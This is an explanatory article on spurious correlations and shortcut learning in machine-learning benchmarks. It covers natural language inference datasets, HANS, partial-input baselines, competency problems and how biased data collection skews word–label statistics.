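# Spurious correlations in machine-learning datasets and structurally diverse sampling

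## What is a spurious correlation, and why does an ordinary test set not reveal it?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a regularity in a dataset that helps predict the right answer but is not part of the ability the dataset's makers want to test. A common example uses photographs of cows and camels. The cows are mostly in pastures and the camels mostly in deserts, so a program that sorts the pictures by the colour of the ground will usually be right, but it will mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that the link between cows and grass exists in the data, and perhaps in the world, but is not the one the developer wanted the program to learn. Statisticians reserve the word "spurious" for correlations that are not causal. Machine-learning researchers use it more loosely and disagree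 about which regularities it covers.

### Features, labels and the random split

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs using a rule that a computer has fitted to examples, rather than one a programmer wrote. Each example pairs an input with its correct answer, called the label. Features are the properties of an input that the model can use. In a collection of film reviews, for instance, the presence of the word "amazing" is a feature and "positive" is a label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels of the training examples as closely as possible.

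A model's success on the examples it was trained on proves little, since a table that stored every answer would do as well. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as a test set and score the model on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. A benchmark is a shared contest that uses this split. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list its components as a learning problem, a standard dataset with a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a well-known early benchmark, the problem is to name the handwritten digit in a small grey picture, and current methods get about 99.87% right.

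Researchers usually divide a dataset at random, shuffling it and setting aside, say, a fifth of the examples as a test set and the rest as a training set. Any pattern then occurs in roughly the same proportion in both sets. Such examples are called "independent and identically distributed", or IID, and this kind of division is called an IID split.

Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the average error on the test items estimates the expected error, which is the average error the model would make over an unlimited supply of items from the same source. The estimate is sound if the test items were not used to build the model, are independent draws from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. It applies only to items from the same source. If nine in ten cows in the collection stand on grass, then about nine in ten cows in the test set do too.

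Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether the score also supports a claim about an ability, such as recognising animals or reasoning about numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. One of its examples is AIME, a mathematics competition taken without a calculator. The setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on AIME questions is weak evidence about arithmetic with larger numbers. Benchmark makers inherit accidental features like this when they reuse material that somebody else produced for another purpose, which is common. In the review, 12.3% of benchmarks drew their items only from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part.

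### From a correlation to a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule a model learns that relies on a spurious correlation. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to chance on pictures that broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

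At least three rules would have passed the original test: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A perfect score on IID data doesn't show which of the three a model follows. An IID test does catch overfitting, where a rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A shortcut passes the test because it works on both sets of examples.

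The correlation is a property of the data, and a model trained on that data may not learn the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it treats all parts of a picture alike.

A model can come to rely on the accidental cue because standard training minimises the average error over the training examples. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that this objective takes no account of whether a feature is the intended one. If the cue predicts the label well and is easier to learn than the intended feature, training will favour it. Ye and colleagues trace such cues mostly to how people select data. Several rules may fit a small dataset equally well, some groups of examples may outnumber others, and chance alone produces patterns in any finite sample.

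### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 items with two possible answers each, and every item contains an accidental cue. The cue points to the right answer in 900 items and to the wrong one in 100. One model only follows the cue. Another has the ability the test is meant to measure, but gets one item in ten wrong, whether the cue points to the right answer or the wrong one.

| Items | Cue-following model | Model with the ability |
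|---|---|---|
| 900 where the cue is right | 900 correct (100%) | 810 correct (90%) |
| 100 where the cue misleads | 0 correct (0%) | 90 correct (90%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 correct (90%) | 900 correct (90%) |
| A different 1,000, with the cue right in half | 500 correct (50%) | 900 correct (90%) |

The two models tie on the leaderboard because they give the same answer on 820 of the 1,000 items and earn the same total score on the 180 where their answers differ.

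The cue-follower's score equals the share of items on which the cue is right, and an IID split keeps that share at its training-data value, here 90%. The other model also scores 90%, but its score does not depend on that share. A larger test set from the same source would not help. With 100,000 items, a researcher would know more precisely that both models score 90%, but would be no closer to telling them apart.

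A real model may use both the cue and the ability. A model that follows the cue on a random half of the items and uses the ability on the rest also scores 90% on the original test, but it scores 45% on the misleading items and 70% on the balanced set. So a model that scores 90% on the original test could rely on the cue to any degree.

Telling the models apart requires items on which the cue doesn't match the right answer. Ye and colleagues describe a standard way of reporting this, called worst-group error, in which evaluators group the items by label and cue, then report the error for the group on which the model does worst. But evaluators can only group the items this way if they already suspect the cue, and they can't identify it from the 90% figure.

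### Two other faults that distort scores

Leaked test items and wrong labels also make scores misleading, and it is easy to lump them in with spurious correlations.

A leak occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into the training data. This breaks the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, that the test items played no part in building the model. A spurious correlation need not break any of the three conditions. The cue-following model above would score about 90% again on 1,000 new items written by the same procedure, so its test score is an accurate estimate of how it does on items of that kind. A model that had memorised leaked items would do worse on the new ones. Bean and colleagues cite a significant drop in scores between GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, and newly written questions of a similar kind. They take the drop as a likely sign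 of leakage.

If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, a model that gets every example right scores 95%. The remedy is to check the labels.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, had both of these flaws. Its answer key is a set of automatic tests that decide whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen from those that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of the audited problems, the tests were flawed and rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had been in models' training data. Neither flaw is a spurious correlation, and fixing both would leave any accidental cues in place.

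### Answers that have parts

In all the cases so far, the answer is a single item, such as "camel" or "star". Other tasks require a structured answer, whose parts can correlate with one another.

Semantic parsing is such a task. It means translating a sentence into a formal program that a computer can run, for instance a database query. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2022), in *Structurally Diverse Sampling for Sample-Efficient Training and Comprehensive Evaluation*, use the query "number of black dogs", for which the program is

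`Count(Filter(Black, Find(Dog)))`

It reads from the inside out. `Find(Dog)` collects the dogs, `Filter` keeps the black ones, and `Count` returns how many there are. The nesting forms a tree, the program's abstract syntax tree:

```
Count
└── Filter
    ├── Black
    └── Find
        └── Dog
```

Any part of this tree that can recur in other programs is a substructure. Three sizes matter for what follows.

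- A bigram is a pair of neighbouring nodes, either parent and child or two adjacent siblings. The tree has five: Count–Filter, Filter–Black, Filter–Find, Find–Dog, and the siblings Black–Find.
- A subtree is a connected piece of the tree, here of at most four nodes. Counting along parent–child links alone there are sixteen, from single nodes up to pieces such as Count–Filter–Find–Dog. Filter and Dog without the Find between them do not count, because they do not touch.
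- A template is the whole program with its specific values replaced by their types, here `Count(Filter(ENTITY, Find(ENTITY)))`. "Number of white cats" has the same template.

Researchers usually score semantic parsers by exact match, the share of test items on which the predicted program equals the correct one. This can be too strict, since two different programs may mean the same thing. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) loosen it with a few hand-written exceptions in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*.

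People who understand "how many hotels are there in Tokyo" and "show me Thai restaurants that allow pets" have no trouble with "how many hotels in Tokyo allow pets". Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021) use this example in *Finding needles in a haystack* to warn that a virtual assistant trained on the first two requests might fail on the third. Handling new combinations of parts that were each seen in training is called compositional generalisation.

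An IID split is a poor test of this ability, because a random shuffle usually puts programs with the same template in both the training and test sets. Oren and colleagues compared it with a compositional split, in which no template from the test set occurs in training. Their parser, trained on 1,619 annotated examples, got 81.2% right on the IID test and 20.1% on the compositional one. A parser can therefore score well on an IID test and still fail on most programs with new templates. The gap alone does not show that spurious correlations are the cause, because some of the test structures may be hard to produce for a model trained on nothing like them.

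Spurious correlations come from parts that often occur together. For example, one request in the data that Oren and colleagues used is for books with a rating of 5 and at least 100 pages. Its program contains the properties `ratingValue` and `numberOfPages`. If the two always occur together in the training programs, the model may learn to emit them together, and then add a page count when a user has asked only about ratings. Oren and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, not a measured result. An IID test would miss the error because the two properties would nearly always appear together in the test programs too. Gupta and colleagues expect such pairings to be common when people collect examples at random without regard to structure.

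### Two kinds of correlation

A correlation between input and label links a feature of the input to the answer, as when sand appears in images labeled "camel" or the word "amazing" appears in positive reviews. To find one, a researcher compares how often a label occurs among items with the feature and how often it occurs overall. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of correlation. It uses the term "competency problems" for tasks in which no single simple feature gives information about the label by itself.

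In a structured output, one part of the correct answer can be correlated with another, as with `ratingValue` and `numberOfPages`. The researcher compares how often two parts occur together with how often they would by chance. If each property appears in 100 of 1,000 programs, about 10 programs will contain both if the properties are independent, and 100 will if they always occur together. Some of these correlations are legitimate. `Filter` must occur with something that supplies a set for it to act on, so that correlation comes from the grammar of the programs rather than from an accident of sampling.

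Which correlations count as suspicious differs between sentiment classification and semantic parsing. A reader judging a film review should not rely on the word "amazing" alone, since the reviewer may be sarcastic or may have written "not amazing". In semantic parsing, the word "dogs" should predict the node `Dog`, and a parser needs to learn that connection. But if every dog in the training programs happened to be black, `Dog` also predicts `Black`, which is a spurious correlation.

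## What is the evidence that models pass benchmarks by shortcuts?

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, or neutral if it could be either. Since the label describes a relation between the two sentences, it should be impossible to work out from either one alone.

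### Guessing the label from half the input

SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, each contain hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs. The premises came from existing text, such as image captions, and crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral one is that the woman is selling sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them.

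In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, while always guessing the most common label would get 34.3% right. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on texts of the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label. This kind of test, in which a model sees only part of each item, is called a partial-input baseline.

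The classifier could do this because crowd workers had habits in how they wrote each type of hypothesis. They often contradicted a premise by adding a negation such as "nobody" or "never", or by writing that someone was sleeping. They wrote entailed hypotheses by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They wrote neutral ones by adding a reason or a purpose, which also made the sentences longer. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose worked example turned dogs into "animals" and had puppies running "to catch a stick". Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier gets its score by combining many small cues.

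Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It was significantly more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. On the other four it gave the most common label every time. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request. But human writing habits can't be the only cause. On SPR, a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from existing annotations, the network scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published result from a model that read both sentences.

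Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models, which saw both sentences, used the same cues. They split each test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but the hard items may be harder for other reasons too. The model must have used some other information as well, because a model that only copied the classifier would have scored zero on the hard items.

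### HANS: items on which a rule fails

A shortcut can also use both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for three rules that a model might follow in place of inference:

- Word overlap: answer "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
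- Constituent: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so a model that followed the rule would be right on about 89% of these pairs.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS by filling nouns and verbs into fixed sentence frames. Half of its 30,000 items follow the rules and half break them. The answer is either "entailment" or "not entailment", so chance accuracy is 50%. The strongest model they tested was BERT, a neural network trained on a large body of general text and then on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%. Its HANS scores were as follows.

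| Rule | Items where the rule is right | Items where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

A model that merely found these sentences difficult might be expected to score about 50% in both columns. Scores far below chance mean that BERT kept answering "entailment" whenever the rules gave that answer. The six figures average about 55%, so the overall score alone would have looked like guessing. People's errors followed a different pattern. Crowd workers got 76% right overall and scored almost the same whether the answer was "entailment" or not, and three linguists got 97%.

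BERT could learn the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to its training data, enlarging it by about 8%, BERT scored 100% on all six groups. Those examples used the same sentence frames as the test, so the model may have learned the frames. When the researchers held some frames back from training, BERT handled some of them well but got every withheld passive sentence wrong. The extra training raised its score on sentence pairs from an unrelated dataset that also break the overlap rule, from 28% to 73% on short pairs but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

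The result for BERT has held up. *UNMASK* (2026), which compares ways of removing shortcuts from text classifiers, reports that an ordinarily trained BERT gets only about 10%, 1% and 5% of the rule-breaking items right. BERT is small by present standards, so these figures don't establish how current language models behave.

### What a partial-input score leaves open

A hypothesis-only score of 67% on SNLI means that a model could score that high without using the premise. A model given both sentences might still use both. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if half of each example is hidden, but may learn the task properly if they can see the whole example.

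To test whether models rely on shortcuts, researchers took items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one item, the premise described a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis that she was riding it in a desert. In the new premise she rides the ox across the Sahara, which entails the same hypothesis. A model that uses only the hypothesis will give the old answer, which is now wrong.

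They edited 300 SNLI items in this way, 50 for each possible change of label. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on ordinary SNLI data and scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of change. It scored 42% on items whose label changed from neutral to entailment, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Another 300 items came from a related task, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa got about 75% of those right, where chance is 50%. A word-counting model that saw the full input scored 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24.3% on the items from the related task.

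So RoBERTa did use the premise, even though its training data was full of cues. But it scored below the 91% it got on the ordinary SNLI test. Some of that drop may come from hypothesis cues that overrode the premise, and some from the edited sentences being unusual.

A low partial-input score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because cues may be spread over both parts of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with artificial versions of SNLI. In one, they added a code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F). Each of the nine pairs stood for one label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with D neutral and A with F contradiction. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so a model that saw only one sentence could learn nothing about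 the label from its code word, but a model that saw both could predict the label from the code words alone.

They then looked for such cues in the real SNLI. A BERT-based classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the items it had previously failed. One of these paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the single word "camera". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", and the most similar training examples had children smiling at cameras. The word helps predict the label statistically, but a person could not infer the answer from it.

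Dataset makers have tried to keep such cues out by having annotators write hypotheses that fool a strong model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) built the ANLI dataset in three rounds of this procedure. Hypothesis-only models do much worse on ANLI than on SNLI or MultiNLI. But the second and third rounds were so hard that reading the premise hardly helped a RoBERTa model trained only on ANLI, which scored about 43% with both sentences and about 42% with the hypothesis alone.

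### Do current language models still use the cues?

A large language model may never have trained on MultiNLI's training set as such, but it has read much of the public web, possibly including the test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight such models on MultiNLI and ANLI after deleting all the nouns from both sentences, which leaves many items that people can't label. To compare models of different strength, they calculated how much of each model's advantage over chance survived:

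R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (original score − chance)

Seven of the eight models answer without writing out their reasoning first. They kept 36–70% of their advantage on MultiNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, kept 70% of its advantage on MultiNLI, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 89.3% to about 72.5% with every noun missing. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers. It kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items per task, so this is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

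Memorised test items could produce the same pattern, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this in two ways. They found no link between how robust the answers to an item were and whether its text appeared in OLMo's public training data. They also created new items that none of the models could have seen, using premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Of these, 168 had hypotheses in MultiNLI's style and 148 had hypotheses written to avoid MultiNLI's best-known cues.

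All eight models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free items (37–57%) when the nouns were deleted. The researchers also tested seven of the models after deleting everything except nouns and verbs, which removes negations such as "not" and "never". Those models kept less of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the cue-free items (62–74%). This reversal is the best reason to think the cues are responsible, because items that were simply easier should have stayed easier. The new items have weaknesses, however. Two language models wrote the hypotheses, most items had a single volunteer annotator, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

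When the words were left intact, the models got 93–98% of the cue-free items right, so they can evidently draw the inference without a cue. Deleting the nouns, like hiding the premise, forces a model to use whatever is left. The experiment therefore shows that current models can exploit MultiNLI's cues, but not that they do so when they are given the whole item.

### Sentence patterns as a cue

The cues described so far are specific to one task. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general cue, a link between a prompt's subject domain and its grammatical pattern. A pattern is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about geography usually come in one pattern, a model may learn to name a country in response to the pattern itself.

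They first created such a link on purpose. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a collection of Wikipedia facts and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The wording was neutral, so only the pattern marked the domain. The pattern for country facts, for example, was that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. They trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an earlier open model, on about 21,600 of these sentences, then asked for the same facts in the usual pattern and in one from another domain.

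The instruction-tuned versions completed 92–94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40–51% when the same facts were put in a borrowed pattern with equally neutral wording. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, dropped the most, from 94% to 40%. When words were replaced with their opposites in the usual pattern, the models still got 90–93% correct. With random words in that pattern, they got only 13–24% correct, so the paper's most striking example, a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is not typical of these models.

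Shaib and colleagues then tested models as released, using prompts from FlanV2, a collection that presents existing datasets in a fixed set of wordings. They couldn't know how often a model had seen each wording in training, so they counted a wording as in-domain for an item if the model answered the item correctly in that wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. They then replaced words with synonyms and tested again. The table gives accuracy on Sentiment140, which asks for the sentiment of short messages, and on E-SNLI, a version of SNLI. Both have three possible answers, so random guessing would give 33%.

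| Model | Sentiment140, in-domain | Sentiment140, cross-domain | E-SNLI, in-domain | E-SNLI, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

These drops are weaker evidence than those in the first experiment. The sorting puts wordings that the model had already failed into the cross-domain group, and a model that failed a wording for any reason is likely to fail it again with synonyms, so some drop would appear even if sentence patterns played no part. By the paper's criteria, a model that relies on the pattern should also do well in-domain when the words make no sense. OLMo-2-7B scored 46% on Sentiment140 with opposites and 15% with random words, which looks more like reliance on particular words. Llama-4-Maverick's unchanged 33% is not evidence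 of robustness, because guessing would give the same score.

OLMo-2-7B is the only one of the four models known to have been trained on these datasets, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models. Their controlled experiment showed that language models can learn this kind of correlation from training data, and that larger size did not prevent it in that experiment.

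### Leaving out the image, the question or the evidence

Partial-input tests also work on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the multiple-choice questions from several visual benchmarks without the images. On MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge with images, it got 52.3% right, while guessing would give 25% with four options and 50% with two. On CV-Bench, which tests visual skills such as judging depth, it scored 44.8%, barely above the chance level of 41.8%.

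CV-Bench looks like the less safe of the two benchmarks once a model can learn from each benchmark's own regularities, though it looks safer before then. Brown and colleagues divided each test set into five parts, trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers of four parts, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had been scored. The figures below are the average probability the model gave to the right option, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's.

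| Benchmark | Text-only model before training | After training on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5% | 39.1% |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% |

Software generated many of the questions in CV-Bench and in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, and their answers follow patterns. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". The training helped much less on MMStar, whose questions were chosen to require the image.

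A model can pick up these patterns without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's generator. Its score rose 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7% to 57.1%) and 18.8 points without it (from 25.9% to 44.7%). Someone who saw only the scores with video could easily mistake the whole gain for better spatial reasoning.

Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's success on MMMU without images mostly to knowledge from its general training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found something similar in BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedical passages. Without the passages, models kept 64–89% of their advantage over chance, although a classifier trained on the questions alone found no useful cue in them. Knowing biology is a real ability, so it counts as a shortcut only if the benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model reads the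 passage.

In multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can also hide the question and show only the candidate answers. In Story Cloze, an early case, a model reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Poliak and colleagues recount that a simple classifier matched or beat the best systems of the time by comparing the writing style of the endings, without using the story.

Some recent benchmarks don't require even that much of the input. In one such task, a model reads the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a job and identifies the step where the agent went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that many failures have no single decisive step. On τ-bench, replaying the run confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. When a failure has no such step, the answer key usually marks the point where the agent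 gave up, and a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. When the researchers scored only the failures with a confirmed decisive step, rules based on position did little better than chance.

### What each kind of test can establish

A benchmark score should be compared with the score a model can get from only part of the input. An 80% score on SNLI is 46 points above the 34% that comes from always giving the most common label, but only 13 points above the 67% available without the premise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses an especially direct test to separate the cue from the right answer, for models that look for an agent's mistake. The evaluator moves a cue within the record but leaves the mistake where it is, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

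| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hide part of the input | How far a model can get on this dataset without the hidden part | Whether a model with the full input works that way, and whether other cues span both parts |
| Train a model on part of the test set's text | How much of the test is predictable from its own regularities | Whether models in ordinary use have learned those regularities |
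| Build items on which a suspected rule fails | Whether a model answers as the rule would | Which other rules it follows, and how much the rule adds to its benchmark score |
| Keep the cue and change the right answer | How often a model gets past the cue | Whether edited items are as difficult as ordinary ones |
| Move the cue and keep the right answer | Whether the cue itself changes the model's answer | The effect of cues nobody has thought to move |

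None of these tests alone shows how much of a benchmark score comes from shortcuts and how much from ability. On HANS, for example, BERT followed the overlap rule almost without exception, but that result doesn't establish how much the rule contributed to its 84% on MultiNLI. The strict rule applies to only about 0.6% of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples (2,158 pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it). If such pairs are as rare in the test set, the strict rule can account for very little of the 84%. A looser habit of answering "entailment" when two sentences share many words could account for more, but HANS does not measure that. To work out what a shortcut contributes to a score, a researcher needs to know how often the cue occurs in the benchmark and how often the model would have got those items wrong without it.

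## Which correlations count as spurious, and why does more data not remove them?

In SNLI, the word "cat" is a clue that a hypothesis contradicts its premise. Almost everyone would call that correlation spurious. The word "not" is also a clue to contradiction, but that correlation is harder to judge, because a negation can make two sentences contradict each other.

Researchers have no agreed rule for which correlations count as spurious. Bell and Wang sorted 287 machine-learning papers by their grounds for objecting to a correlation, counting a paper more than once if it gave several. In 44% of the papers, an objection was that the correlation would fail on new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that a model could do harm by relying on it, and in 18% that a person would not use it. Only 4% applied the causal definition that statisticians use.

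The different grounds for calling a correlation spurious often lead to the same answer. For example, one network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. The token's correlation with pneumonia is spurious on all of these grounds. But they lead to different answers for words that contribute to the meaning of a sentence, such as "not" in a hypothesis or "amazing" in a film review.

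### The strictest definition

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. A competency problem has no such correlations. With two labels, that means

p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature i

Here y is the label, say "positive", and x_i is the presence of feature i, say the word "amazing". The left-hand side is the share of examples containing "amazing" that are labeled "positive". With three labels, the required share is one-third.

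Real film reviews do not meet this condition, since most reviews that contain "amazing" are positive. Gardner and colleagues accept that a program built only to sort reviews should use the word, but they are concerned with tests of understanding. The correlation comes from reviewers' habits, because they mostly use "amazing" sincerely and without negating it. Understanding a review means working out how its words combine, and a model can score well without doing this if single words predict the label.

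The definition depends on what counts as a simple feature, and Gardner and colleagues admit that their choice of single words is somewhat arbitrary. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) points out that the same argument applies to phrases such as "very good", which usually signals approval but does not in "not very good". If every cue that context can reverse is spurious, there is no obvious limit to the number of spurious cues.

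### How biased collection creates a correlation

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show how a dataset drifts away from the competency condition. The model starts from a fair source, in which half of the examples containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative. A collector draws examples one at a time. If a negative example contains "amazing", the collector rejects it with probability r and draws another. The collector keeps all other examples.

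Suppose 1,000 of the draws contain "amazing". The collector keeps all 500 positive ones and, on average, 500 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positives among those kept is therefore

500 / (500 + 500 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The replacement draws follow the same rule, so they leave this share unchanged. Gardner and colleagues reach the same result with a longer derivation. If f is the word's frequency in the fair source, the probability that a kept example contains the word and is positive is f / (2 − fr), and the probability that it contains the word at all is f(2 − r) / (2 − fr). Dividing the first by the second gives 1 / (2 − r). The frequency cancels, so a rare word becomes as skewed as a common one if r is the same for both.

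The share is 0.5 at r = 0, 0.556 at r = 0.2, and 1 at r = 1, where "amazing" never appears in a negative example. A crowd worker who seldom thinks of using "amazing" in a negative review produces the same skew without discarding any examples. Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as an approximation of what such habits produce.

### Why a larger sample keeps the bias

In an actual dataset, the observed share varies by chance around 1 / (2 − r). If the word occurs n times and p stands for 1 / (2 − r), the variance of the observed share is

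p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² × n)

The formula printed in the paper mistakenly squares the whole fraction (1 − r) / (2 − r)². At r = 0.2, this would make the standard deviation about half its true size. The error does not affect the test described below.

As n grows, the variance shrinks towards zero and the observed share converges to 1 / (2 − r) rather than 0.5, because each new example comes from the same biased procedure.

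To decide whether an observed share p̂ is evidence of bias, Gardner and colleagues calculate how many standard deviations it lies above 0.5, using the standard deviation that an unbiased word would have:

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

They set the significance level at 1%. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so around 280 unbiased words would pass a 1% test by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% by the number of words, which raises the required z to about 4.96. The smallest share that counts as evidence of bias is then 0.5 + 4.96 / (2√n).

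The table applies this to a word with r = 0.2, whose expected share is always 0.556.

| Occurrences of the word | Share needed to detect a bias | Chance of detecting this one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.611 | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.578 | about 7% |
| 2,000 | 0.555 | about 50% |
| 5,000 | 0.535 | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.525 | almost certain |

The bias is the same in every row. Gardner and colleagues write that realistic datasets deviate more and more from competency problems as they grow. This is true only in the sense that more words reach statistical significance, because a larger dataset makes existing bias easier to detect. They found far fewer suspect words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole dataset, as expected.

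In small datasets, correlations can also arise by chance. If an unbiased word occurs 100 times, the probability that its share is at least 0.556 is more than one in ten. A model that learns such a pattern is overfitting, which an IID test detects. More data removes chance patterns, but not correlations that come from the collection procedure.

Data from other annotators can help if their habits differ. For example, one annotator may avoid a word in negative reviews and another may avoid it in positive ones, so the two biases partly cancel. Gardner and colleagues expect this to work only for personal quirks, not for habits that all annotators share or pick up from the same instructions.

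Language models can now write examples in almost any quantity, but their text has its own patterns that correlate with the labels. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023, write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, using the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. BERT classifiers correctly labelled 86–96% of the machine-written test items from the hypothesis alone, compared with 72% for SNLI itself. In GPT-4's training examples, "swimming" occurred 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions. In Mistral's, "not" occurred 8,068 times, 94% of them in contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the examples, though most makers of such datasets would. Without filtering, asking the same model for ten times as many hypotheses would produce a bigger dataset with the same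 correlations between words and labels.

### Which words fail the test in SNLI

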